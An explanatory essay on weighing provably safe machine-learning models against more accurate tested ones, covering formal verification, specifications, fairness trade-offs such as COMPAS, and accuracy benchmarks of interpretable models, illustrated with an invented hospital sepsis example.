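# Choosing between a machine-learning model that can be proved safe and a more accurate one that can only be tested

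## What it means to guarantee a model's behaviour

Engineers build a machine-learning model by running a training procedure that adjusts a computer program until its outputs fit a collection of past cases, instead of writing the program's rules by hand. This makes the model's behaviour hard to guarantee. For ordinary hardware and software, engineers can use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design has some property on every possible input. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) names Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that do so. Engineers can also prove such properties for some machine-learning models, mostly small or simple ones. Larger models often make fewer mistakes, but the case for trusting them usually rests on tests. Someone choosing a model for a hospital or a bank may therefore have to choose between provable behaviour and greater accuracy.

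In an invented example, a hospital admits 100,000 patients a year, and 2,000 of them have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital can run one of two models, each of which turns a patient's measurements into a risk score and raises an alarm when the score is high. A small decision tree misses 400 of the 2,000 cases. A neural network misses 240 at the same false-alarm rate, so it would catch 160 more patients a year. But a computer has proved that the tree's risk score never falls when a patient's blood lactate rises and nothing else changes. The hospital has only tested the network for this. Its analysts raised the lactate value in a few hundred old records that looked tricky, and no score fell.

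A decision tree is a flowchart. Each branching point compares one measurement with a threshold, and the result determines the next branch. Every path ends at a leaf that holds a score. A tree with 30 leaves can give at most 30 different scores, so a computer can compare them all. A neural network passes the measurements through layers of small arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up and applies a simple function, very often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. In a network with 300 ReLU units, each unit's output is either zero or positive, which gives 2^300 possible combinations, far too many to check one by one.

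A hospital would care about the lactate property because a model can predict accurately on past records and still be unsafe for deciding treatment. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Asthmatic patients in the records had died less often because they had received more aggressive treatment. Used for triage, the model would have led doctors to withhold that treatment. A sepsis model could go wrong the same way if doctors had always rushed to treat patients with high lactate, and testing its accuracy on the same records would not expose the error.

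### Three grades of assurance

| Grade | What it claims | Over which inputs | On what assumptions | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | The model has the stated property, with no exceptions | Every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has yet seen | The statement captures what matters, the proof contains no error, and the running program matches the model in the proof | A single input that breaks the property |
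| Statistical | The model fails no more often than a stated rate, with a stated confidence | Cases from the same source as the sample | The sample was random and future cases resemble it | A failure rate in new cases clearly above the bound |
| Heuristic | The model seems safe enough; no proof and no valid number | The cases people tried, and others they judge to be similar | The testers looked in the right places | Nothing decisively; each failure lowers confidence |

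The tests on the hospital's network give a heuristic guarantee, because the analysts chose the records by eye. Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model fail, and partial explanations of how a model works also give heuristic guarantees. The analysts could have obtained a stronger guarantee with little extra effort. If they had drawn 3,000 of the year's records at random, raised lactate by a fixed amount in each, and seen no score fall, they could have claimed with 95 per cent confidence that such a rise lowers the score in fewer than one record in 1,000. Across 100,000 admissions, the score could still fall for nearly 100 patients, so finding one such patient would not refute the claim. The claim would no longer be supported if the hospital started to admit a different mix of people.

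One such patient would refute the proof about the tree. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) describes formal verification as seeking certainty about a technical claim, subject to certain assumptions. The proof about the tree covers combinations of age, pulse and lactate that no patient has ever had, but it does not cover a laboratory machine that reports the wrong lactate.

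The guarantee also does not cover the 400 missed cases. A grade of assurance applies to a particular claim about a model, so the same model can have different grades for different claims. The miss counts for both the tree and the network come from past patients, so they are statistical evidence at best. A patient would probably ask whether the alarm will go off, and on that question the tree has no better grade of evidence than the network and has missed more cases.

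Wing explains why that question is hard to answer by proof. Verification traditionally checks whether a model M satisfies a property P, written M ⊨ P. For a learned model she adds the data, D, giving D, M ⊨ P, because many desirable properties, including accuracy and fairness, hold only for certain kinds of data. A proof then requires a description of the data the model will meet in future, and that description may rest on the same assumptions used to build the model. Wing suggests statistical checks on the description as one way to avoid this circularity. The lactate property needs no such description because it concerns every possible input.

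### Soundness, completeness and counterexamples

A verifier is a program that looks for a proof that a model meets a specification, which states exactly the property and the inputs on which it must hold. The verifier returns true, false or unknown. An input that breaks the property is a counterexample. For the lactate property, a counterexample is a pair of imaginary patients, identical except for lactate, where the one with more lactate gets the lower score. Anyone can check it by running the model on both patients.

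A verifier can find failures that testing has missed. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained decision trees to imitate neural networks that played simple games, including a toy version of Pong in which a paddle has to keep a ball from hitting the floor. The Pong tree played perfectly in testing, but a verifier that covered a whole range of starting positions and speeds found a start from which the tree loses. The researchers lengthened the paddle slightly and could then prove that the tree never loses.

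A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete because they work with ranges instead of exact values. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and the task is to prove that x − x is never negative. The result is always zero, but a method that tracks only the range of each term calculates a result between −1 and 1, so it cannot prove the property. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the outputs of neural networks, uses the term "don't know" state for cases where a property is true but the verifier cannot prove it. An answer of "unknown" about the hospital's network would therefore not be evidence against it.

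A verifier that is complete but not sound is easy to build and of little use. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use a looser definition, under which a verifier is complete if it answers "true" whenever the property is true. They point out that a search for counterexamples meets this definition if it answers "true" whenever it finds none. A hospital that concludes a model has no failures because its tests found none is using this kind of verifier.

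Verifiers that are sound in theory can still have bugs. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples that the usual search methods would miss. Any verifier that claimed a proof on one of these cases had to be wrong, and the test exposed bugs in three leading tools. Under the current rules of the field's annual competition, described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. When two tools disagree, the tool that claims a violation must produce a counterexample, which the organisers run through the network. The tool that came fourth still had 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample (the tally does not separate the two).

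A proof about a network may also fail to hold when the network runs on a real computer, because computers round their sums and the order of addition can change the result. For example, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 can come out as 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and behave badly on particular hardware, and these networks fooled every verifier the team tested. The attack needs a malicious builder, so it should worry a hospital that buys its network more than one that trains its own. A single decision tree leaves much less room for this attack, since it compares numbers with thresholds and looks up a score.

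### Readable, verifiable and accurate

A model can be simple, readable by people, or verifiable by a computer, and it can have any one of these properties without the other two. People often assume that a simple model automatically has all three, and that getting them means giving up accuracy.

Under Lipton's strict test for readability, a person should be able to take the inputs and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. By that test, he argues, a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A computer easily verified the game-playing trees of Bastani and colleagues, which had up to about 1,000 nodes, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) denies that deep trees from this method are interpretable, because people cannot do the computation themselves. Small trees are not always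 interpretable either. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza (2022) found that paths through a tree routinely include conditions that are not needed to determine the answer, which makes the path a longer explanation than necessary.

A model can also be verifiable but useless. If a program gives every patient the same score, a one-line proof shows that the score never falls when lactate rises, but the score can't help doctors tell which patients are sicker.

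It is rarer for a model to be readable but not verifiable, but a paper checklist with the item "looks worse than yesterday" is an example. Any nurse can follow it, but no computer can prove how it will behave, because recorded data don't determine the answer to that item. The checklist isn't necessarily accurate, either.

Accuracy can come apart from verifiability even between two versions of the same network. Ladner and colleagues report on image classifiers that their builders had trained specifically to be easy to verify. The property was local robustness, meaning that the answer stays the same when every pixel changes by up to a small amount. On one task the standard network was right on 83.5 per cent of images, and a verifier proved it both right and robust on 66.0 per cent. A wider version was right more often, on 85.4 per cent, but the proved share fell to 60.3. Much of the shortfall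 was unfinished work. The verifier ran out of its 1,000 seconds on 14.3 per cent of the wider network's images, against 6.6 per cent for the standard one. If all the unfinished cases were in truth robust, the wider network would come out slightly ahead. (With larger pixel changes, and on a second set of images, the two widths were nearly level.)

A neural network can also come with a proof. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) compares several designs whose structure guarantees monotonicity, which means that raising a chosen input can never lower the output. One of its test datasets, on heart disease, has 13 inputs, and the guarantee is required for two of them. These networks are no easier to interpret than other neural networks.

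Checking an existing network is harder. Wurm (2026) shows in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that deciding whether a ReLU network is monotone is co-NP-complete, a result already known from earlier work on rules extracted from networks. One pair of imaginary patients is enough to prove that a network is not monotone, but nobody knows a method that quickly confirms monotonicity for every monotone network. This describes the worst case, and a verifier might settle the question for a particular sepsis network in minutes. The hospital's network may have only been tested because of how its makers designed it, or because nobody has tried a verifier on it. It would be worth finding out which before deciding which model to run.

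### The difficulties as they looked in 2020

In April 2020 Brundage and colleagues described formal verification for machine learning as still in its infancy and named three obstacles. First, most of the properties that make a system dependable had never been formally specified for learned models, and experts had to write a specification for each application. Second, some systems had components that were hard to model mathematically. Third, real models were usually too large for the techniques to handle. They saw more immediate use for proof in the conventional software around a model, where existing tools had already found memory leaks and possible divisions by zero in a popular vision program.

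The verification competition began the same year, and its 2026 edition shows some of the change since then. Ladner and colleagues list a benchmark that uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training), though the properties to be verified concern only small changes to the pixels of given images. There has been less progress with components that are hard to verify than with size. The competition includes transformers, the design behind today's language models, but the team that proposed them shortened them to two or three layers and replaced one standard component. These simplified transformers classify about 60 per cent of their test images correctly.

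Specifications now extend beyond robustness. The 2026 benchmarks include monotonicity for a network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts, and for networks inside database and video-streaming systems. Monotonicity involves two runs of the same network, and the competition's original specification language could not directly express such properties. The language's designers released a second version in 2026 to remove such limits.

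## Writing down the property to be guaranteed

The specification that a verifier checks consists of a condition Φ on the input and a condition Ψ on the output, in the notation of *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026). A model meets the specification if every input that satisfies Φ produces an output that satisfies Ψ.

Suppose doctors at the hospital with the two sepsis models worry that a model might overlook someone who is plainly very ill. They have to express "plainly very ill" and "overlook" in numbers. Φ might be a lactate above 4 millimoles per litre and a systolic blood pressure below 90, with every other measurement allowed to take any possible value. Ψ might be a risk score above the alarm threshold. The guarantee would then not cover a patient with a lactate of 3.9, however ill. Ladner and colleagues explain that in the verification competition, the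 specification describes a counterexample, which here would be a patient with high lactate, low blood pressure and a score at or below the alarm threshold. A tool proves the property by showing that no input fits this description.

Sometimes a developer can meet such a requirement without retraining the model. In *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence*, Gisolfi (2022) adjusted only the alarm threshold of a tree ensemble until the ensemble provably met a clinical safety constraint. He could then pick the threshold that gave the fewest false alarms while still meeting the constraint.

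Ordinary software often has obvious properties to prove, such as that a program eventually stops. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that it is less clear what "correct" means for a neural network. Anyone who could define it fully would probably not need the network. If the hospital had a formula that picked out exactly the patients with sepsis, it would use the formula. Specifications therefore usually cover only part of good behaviour.

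### Five properties as formulas

In the table, x, x′ and y are patients' records, f(x) is the risk score and c(x) is the decision on whether to raise the alarm. For models that decide partly at random, M(x) gives the probability of each decision.

| Property | Formula | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Output range | a ≤ f(x) ≤ b for every x in a set X | Single inputs |
| Local robustness around a record x₀ | c(x) = c(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε | Single inputs, since x₀ is fixed |
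| Monotonicity in lactate | f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever lactate(x) ≤ lactate(x′) and all other measurements are equal | Pairs of inputs |
| Individual fairness | D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every x and y | Pairs of inputs |
| Demographic parity | P(alarm, given group A) = P(alarm, given group B) | A probability distribution over people |

The doctors' requirement is an output range with no upper limit, and the standard properties for aircraft collision-avoidance networks also restrict outputs over a region of inputs. For local robustness, the hospital might set ε to the measurement error of its laboratory's machines. Local robustness covers only inputs within ε of the chosen records. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) therefore calls for global properties, which compare all pairs of inputs.

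A strict global version would be useless, though. If measurements can take any value in a range, two patients on either side of the alarm boundary can be arbitrarily close, so only a model that gives everyone the same answer would pass. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* avoids this by making the requirement depend on the network's confidence. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) instead gives the network an extra output for marking inputs where it is not robust.

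The competition's first specification language could not directly express properties of pairs. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that users had to merge two copies of a network into one larger network, so the file they verified was different from the one they deployed. The second version also requires users to declare the type of number the network uses, which matters because solvers often assume exact real numbers.

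The formula for individual fairness comes from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011). The distance d(x, y) measures how different two people are for the task, and D measures how different their chances of each outcome are. With only two possible outcomes, D can be the gap between two probabilities. If two patients are 0.05 apart and one has a 30 per cent chance of an alarm, the other's chance must lie between 25 and 35 per cent. A model that never decides at random can only produce gaps of 0 or 1, so any two patients less than 1 apart would need the same decision. For the hospital's models, it makes more sense to limit the gap between risk scores to some constant times d.

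The difficulty is choosing the distance d. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit one, who have different measurements but may have a similar risk of stroke. Dwork and colleagues want the distance to be public and open to challenge, and expect that usually either a regulator would impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. They admit that justifying access to it is one of the most challenging parts of their approach.

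Demographic parity concerns rates, so no single patient or pair of patients can violate it. The language of Roy and colleagues includes comparisons, arithmetic, "and" and "or", but it cannot express a probability over people. A hospital can count last year's alarms exactly, but for next year's patients it has to describe future data, which is the problem Wing raised. In her example, a recruiting tool doesn't need to be fair on every conceivable population, so someone has to specify which populations count.

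Demographic parity also allows unfairness to individuals. A bank could lend to the same share of applicants in two groups but choose the most creditworthy applicants in one and random applicants in the other. Conversely, Dwork and colleagues prove that individual fairness implies parity only when the two groups are similar under d.

### Fairness criteria that conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied three requirements that all sound like fairness. The first, calibration within groups, means for example that in each group, 80 per cent of people with a score of 0.8 turn out to be positive cases. The second is that positive cases have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that negative cases do too. These two generalise equal error rates.

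A hypothetical court tool scores each defendant's chance of re-arrest as 0.8 or 0.2 and labels those who score 0.8 as high-risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Re-arrests | 500 | 320 |
| Score 0.8 | 500 people, 400 re-arrests | 200 people, 160 re-arrests |
| Score 0.2 | 500 people, 100 re-arrests | 800 people, 160 re-arrests |
| False-positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 680 = 5.9% |
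| False-negative rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 160 / 320 = 50% |

The tool is perfectly calibrated, but among people the police never re-arrest, it labels 20 per cent of group A high-risk and 6 per cent of group B. It also misses half the re-arrests in group B, compared with a fifth in group A.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a formula that shows why this happens:

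FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate (the share of the group that the police re-arrest), PPV is the share of high-risk labels that are correct, and FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates. The formula follows from counting cases. True positives make up p(1 − FNR) of the group, and for each true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Multiplying these two quantities gives the share of the group that are false positives, and dividing that by 1 − p, the share not re-arrested, gives the FPR. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ.

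If the court required error rates of 20 per cent in both groups, the tool would flag 256 of the 320 people in group B whom the police re-arrest and 136 of the other 680. Only 65 per cent of its high-risk labels in group B would be correct, compared with 80 per cent in group A.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a scoring method can meet all three of their requirements only if it can predict perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. A method can come close to meeting all three only if one of these conditions is close to true. The result holds for human judges as well as for algorithms.

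The work grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants supports both claims. The base rates of reoffending were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones. If PPV and false-negative rates were equal for both groups, her formula would give a false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

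*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) partly solves this problem by calibrating the score and separately equalising the error rates of the high-risk label, and applies the method to COMPAS. The label itself would then be less reliable for one group, as with the 65 and 80 per cent figures above.

A proof of calibration does not establish how errors are distributed between the groups. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, it implies that at least one of the other two requirements fails. The choice of criterion depends on how the score is used. If a high-risk label adds 12 months to a sentence, people in group A whom the police would never re-arrest serve on average 1.7 months more than their counterparts in group B. If the label brings a place on a support programme, the greater worry may be that the tool misses half of group B's re-arrests.

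### How a true proof can miss the concern

Sometimes the property is too narrow. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) explains that researchers have concentrated on local robustness because it is well defined even for images and text, where a fuller specification is often impractical or impossible. But a robust model can still make wrong predictions. Gisolfi, who worked on models for radiation checks at ports of entry, looked for models that were robust only when their predictions were correct. The right amount of robustness also depends on the task. Wing points out that a program looking for cars on the road should ignore a dent in a door, while one doing quality control in a car factory should not.

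Fairness properties can be too narrow in another way. Wurm formalises counterfactual fairness as the requirement that changing a protected attribute, such as sex or race, never changes the decision. A lender's model could meet this requirement and still use postcodes that reveal race almost as well as the attribute itself. Other properties are too strict. Exact non-interference requires that an output not depend at all on a secret part of the input. Wurm expects a trained network to fail this if the secret correlates with anything in its data, typically by a margin too small to matter. People usually want the output not to depend appreciably on the secret, which is a harder kind of problem to decide.

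The recorded outcome may also be only a proxy for the harm. Courts care about reoffending, but the outcome Kleinberg and colleagues describe is a future arrest. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, a tool can be perfectly calibrated for arrests and still overstate that group's offending. The hospital has the same problem if its records show only the sepsis cases that doctors recognised.

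The input set may leave out cases that occur in use. One benchmark in the 2026 competition, for indoor robots, covers camera movements. These are more realistic than arbitrary pixel changes, but they are tiny, in one example a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark uses a second neural network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the property covers the images that this network can produce. This can bring a specification closer to real distribution shift, but *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) warns that the guarantee is then only as good as the network inside the specification.

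An input set can also be too wide. A verifier may then report a counterexample that no real patient could resemble. Gisolfi's thesis includes a method for keeping counterexamples plausible.

The property that gets proved is furthest from the original concern when the model handles language. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark motivated partly by chatbots that give harmful medical advice. Its designers took sentences from a medical dataset and made variants with the same meaning by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase them. A program turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and the designers drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The property is that a small network puts every point in the box in the same class. *NLP Verification* (2024) describes an "embedding gap" in this approach, where sentences with similar meanings may become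 points that are far apart, and even a verified box can fail to match the meaning it should capture. It reports that boxes built from rephrased sentences reduce the problem. Even with a perfect box, the proof would cover only a filter that sorts sentences, not the chatbot's answers.

A program can check that an output is between 0 and 1 by reading a number, but nobody has written "the assistant does not help with serious harm" as a formula that a verifier could check. Whether an answer helps with harm depends on who reads it, what they already know and what they do next. The same answer about a drug's lethal dose is useful to both a nurse and a poisoner. Gisolfi calls Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human a great example of a critical design specification, but the properties he verified are far narrower. Developers could train a classifier to score harm and try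 to prove that the score stays low, but the classifier would only be a proxy for the harm requirement. Wing concludes that people can verify only what they can formalise. People who write specifications for general-purpose AI constantly run into this limit.

### Questions for a reviewer

- Who chose each number in the specification, and would a slightly different number change the result?
- What is the worst model that would still pass?
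- Does the property concern single inputs, pairs, or rates in a population? If it concerns rates, who checked the description of the population?
- What did the data record in place of the outcome people care about?
- How many of last year's real cases, including the accidents and near misses, fall inside the input set?
- If the property is a fairness criterion, which other criteria must fail when it holds, and who bears the resulting errors?
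- Did the verifier check the same file, arithmetic and alarm threshold that will run in use?

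## Measuring the accuracy a simpler model gives up

In the invented example, the hospital would miss 160 more cases of sepsis a year with the tree than with the network. A real hospital would have to estimate the difference from past records, and a careless comparison can make it look much larger or smaller than it is.

### Running a fair comparison

The hospital should tune both models with equal effort. Tuning means trying different values for settings that training does not adjust, such as the maximum depth of a tree, and keeping those that work best on records set aside for this. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) gave every method the same limit of 50 trials and one processor core. They also describe a case where unequal tuning probably changed the result. The developers of IGANN had found that it could beat the explainable boosting machine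 (EBM), a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, but they had not let EBM use pairs of inputs, as it normally can. When Billa and colleagues allowed this, EBM often did better.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model and adding complexity in stages, measuring the gain each time. The hospital might find that a model more complex than the tree but simpler than the network catches most of the 160 cases.

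Both models should then face the same held-out records, which neither has seen in training or tuning. Suppose the hospital holds out 10,000 admissions, 200 of them with sepsis. The tree misses 40 cases and the network misses 24. Both models miss 18 of these, so the tree alone misses b = 22 and the network alone misses c = 6. With n = 200 cases, an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in miss rates is

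(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives a difference of 8 percentage points, with an interval from 2.9 to 13.1. Over a year with 2,000 cases, the network would catch about 60 to 260 more of them. If the hospital had tested each model on a different 200 patients, the interval would have been wider, from 0.9 to 15.1 points, because one group might happen to contain more of the difficult cases.

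The last step is to convert the difference into errors per 1,000 decisions and weight each type of error by the harm it does. The table adds invented false-alarm figures and a version of the network with a lower alarm threshold.

| | Missed cases per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | All errors | Harm if a miss counts as 20 false alarms | Harm if a miss counts as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 4 | 50 | 54 | 130 | 450 |
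| Network | 2.4 | 50 | 52.4 | 98 | 290 |
| Network, lower threshold | 1.5 | 110 | 111.5 | 140 | 260 |
| Never raise the alarm | 20 | 0 | 20 | 400 | 2,000 |

Ordinary accuracy counts all errors equally, and by that measure the best policy is never to raise the alarm. The best network setting depends on how heavily each type of error is weighted, and the hospital's doctors are better placed to choose those weights than its analysts.

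Researchers often report the AUROC instead, which is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Models with nearly the same AUROC can make very different numbers of errors. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) trained EBMs to detect card fraud. A new training procedure raised the AUROC only from 0.983 to 0.985, but it cut missed frauds from 26 to 18 out of 123 and false alarms from 10 to 3.

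### Rudin's claim and the Rashomon set

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. Her claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of patients' ages, lactate levels and blood pressures. On such data, she writes, neural networks and tree ensembles often predict no better than short rule lists or logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability.

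She also argues that comparisons on a fixed dataset miss part of the benefit of a readable model. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by interpreting the results and correcting the data, and its most accurate models were simple. Someone who could read the pneumonia model that Lipton describes might have noticed that it rated asthmatics as low risk and asked why.

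Rudin's explanation for the missing trade-off is the Rashomon set, named after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If L(f) is the error of model f and f* is the best model available, the Rashomon set contains every model with

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

for some small tolerance ε. With limited and noisy data, many quite different models may fit about equally well. Rudin argues that a large set of this kind is likely to include at least one interpretable model. This is plausible but not guaranteed, since every accurate model for a given problem could be complicated. The only way to find out is to look for a simple one.

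Finding the best small tree is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. In *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles*, McTavish, Zhong and colleagues (2021) speed up the search using a more complex model. They first train boosted trees, a model that adds up many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Their program then keeps only the thresholds that are important to the boosted model's predictions and looks for the single tree with the lowest sum of error and a penalty for each leaf.

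McTavish and colleagues prove a limit on how much accuracy this loses. Suppose the penalty is 0.001 per leaf, and some 20-leaf tree gives the same answers as the boosted model on the training cases. If the search returns a 9-leaf tree, its training error is at most 1.1 percentage points above the boosted model's (11 fewer leaves × 0.001). The limit applies only to the training cases, so the hospital would still need its held-out test.

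Models in the same Rashomon set can treat individuals very differently, because equally accurate models can make their errors on different people. Two models that each classify 70 per cent of people correctly could disagree about as many as 60 per cent of all the people they classify.

### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending that ProPublica criticised. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that a list of three if-then rules, based mainly on age and the number of past crimes, predicts re-arrest as accurately. The CORELS algorithm learned these rules from data.

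A shorter list also reduces typing errors. If each of 130 entries in a COMPAS survey independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, 73 per cent of the surveys will contain at least one mistake. With two entries, the figure would be 2 per cent.

However, a tie with COMPAS does not show that complexity is useless. Rudin uses "black box" both for models too complicated to understand and for models a company keeps secret. COMPAS is secret, and its accuracy may be well below that of a modern complex model. McTavish and colleagues made a more informative comparison, testing simple models against boosted trees on the same records of 6,907 people. On one test group, a tree with seven leaves was right 68.9 per cent of the time and one with nine leaves 69.6 per cent, a difference of about ten people. Across their test groups, such trees were competitive with a boosted model made of 100 small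 trees, and sometimes beat it. The same was broadly true of their data on credit risk and on re-arrests elsewhere.

This supports Rudin's claim for re-arrest, although she helped develop the tree method. But the models tie at a low accuracy, with about 300 errors per 1,000 predictions. Much of what leads to an arrest is not in anyone's records, so simple and complex models may both be close to the best accuracy the data allow. A hospital can't assume the same about sepsis, where the measurements may contain much more information.

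### Recent evidence from tables of data

Billa and colleagues ran one of the largest recent comparisons, testing interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. They count 16 methods, nine that predict numbers and seven that choose between two classes, but four methods are in both groups, so only 12 are distinct. They trained and tested every suitable method on four different splits of each dataset, and they limited trees to a depth of six to keep them readable.

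On the 137 datasets that required predicting a number, EBM came first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came next, along with IGANN and a polynomial method. Single trees were in the bottom group. On the 79 classification datasets, EBM had a slight lead and naive Bayes was clearly the worst. The other methods overlapped so much that the researchers found no stable ranking, and nothing they measured about a dataset reliably predicted which method would win. Sepsis prediction is a classification task, so the hospital would have to try several simple models.

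The study compares interpretable methods only with each other, so it cannot show how much less accurate they are than black boxes. But its results show that the accuracy gap between a single decision tree and a neural network may overstate how much accuracy a hospital would lose by choosing an interpretable model.

There is more direct evidence for additive models, the family that includes EBM. They have the form

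score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

where each f is a curve that shows how one measurement raises or lowers the score. EBM can also add terms for pairs of measurements. Billa and colleagues describe a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, focused on additive models, as strong evidence against the presumed trade-off, though they criticise its narrow choice of datasets. Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce a benchmark in which EBM matches XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. The AUROCs were 0.928 and 0.927 for predicting income and 0.981 for both models on card fraud. On heart disease EBM led by 0.898 to 0.851, but plain logistic regression scored 0.895. These figures come from the documentation of the software that includes EBM, and there are only three datasets.

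Single trees do less well against XGBoost. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) reports results for seven public datasets. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the classes. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and a perfect model scores 1.

| Task | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost | XGBoost's lead over the better simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers leaving a bank | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.015 |
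| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 | 0.015 |
| Income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.028 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 | 0.036 |
| Car ratings | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.042 |
| Forest type | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.098 |
| Phases of a gesture | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.190 |

XGBoost scores higher on all seven datasets, by small margins on bank customers and credit and by large ones on forests and gestures. The credit dataset has only 1,000 cases, so a lead of 0.015 there could easily be due to chance. Rudin's condition might explain the gesture result, since a single reading from a motion sensor means little by itself. It explains the forest result less well, because elevation and soil type are meaningful features. The forest dataset has 581,012 cases, and a large model may be able to use that many examples to learn fine distinctions that a small model cannot represent.

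Newer models have also raised the standard for simple ones. Tabular foundation models are transformers trained on millions of artificial tables. They can take in a real table of past cases and predict new ones without further training. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, modified one called TabICL so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes in past cases. A doctor, for example, could see which earlier patients counted most. They tested this version, KernelICL, on 55 datasets with two classes each.

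| Model | Average accuracy | Errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL, average of 32 runs | 83.33% | 167 |
| TabPFN v2, another foundation model | 83.16% | 168 |
| TabICL, single run | 83.05% | 170 |
| KernelICL | 82.88% | 171 |
| KernelICL, five most similar cases only | 81.28% | 187 |
| XGBoost, default settings | 80.99% | 190 |

KernelICL makes fewer than two extra errors per 1,000 compared with a single run of TabICL. But on average it spreads its weights over the equivalent of 29 per cent of the training cases. With 10,000 past patients, a doctor would have to look at about 2,900 of them to account for one prediction. The five-case version is far easier to inspect but makes about 18 more errors per 1,000 than TabICL.

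Much of the evidence for simple models shows only that they match boosted trees. If foundation models are two percentage points more accurate than boosted trees, a simple model that matches XGBoost gives up about 20 correct decisions per 1,000. The true figure may be smaller, because Miftachov and colleagues did not tune XGBoost. They also mention that a later version, TabPFN-2.5, only matches complex combinations of models tuned for four hours.

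### Images, speech and language

Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, where the features are not meaningful in her sense. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and no single one reveals much about what the picture shows. If the photographer moves the camera slightly, almost every number changes even though the scene is the same, so a small decision tree that compares a few pixels with thresholds would give unstable answers.

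Speech and language raise similar problems. A recording of a word has different values at each instant if the speaker starts a moment later or talks faster. In text, a word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and its effect depends on its position. A model of speech or text has to work out useful features from the raw input, and large networks are good at this because they build those features up over many layers. A sepsis model, by contrast, is given useful features, such as the lactate value a laboratory has measured from a blood sample.

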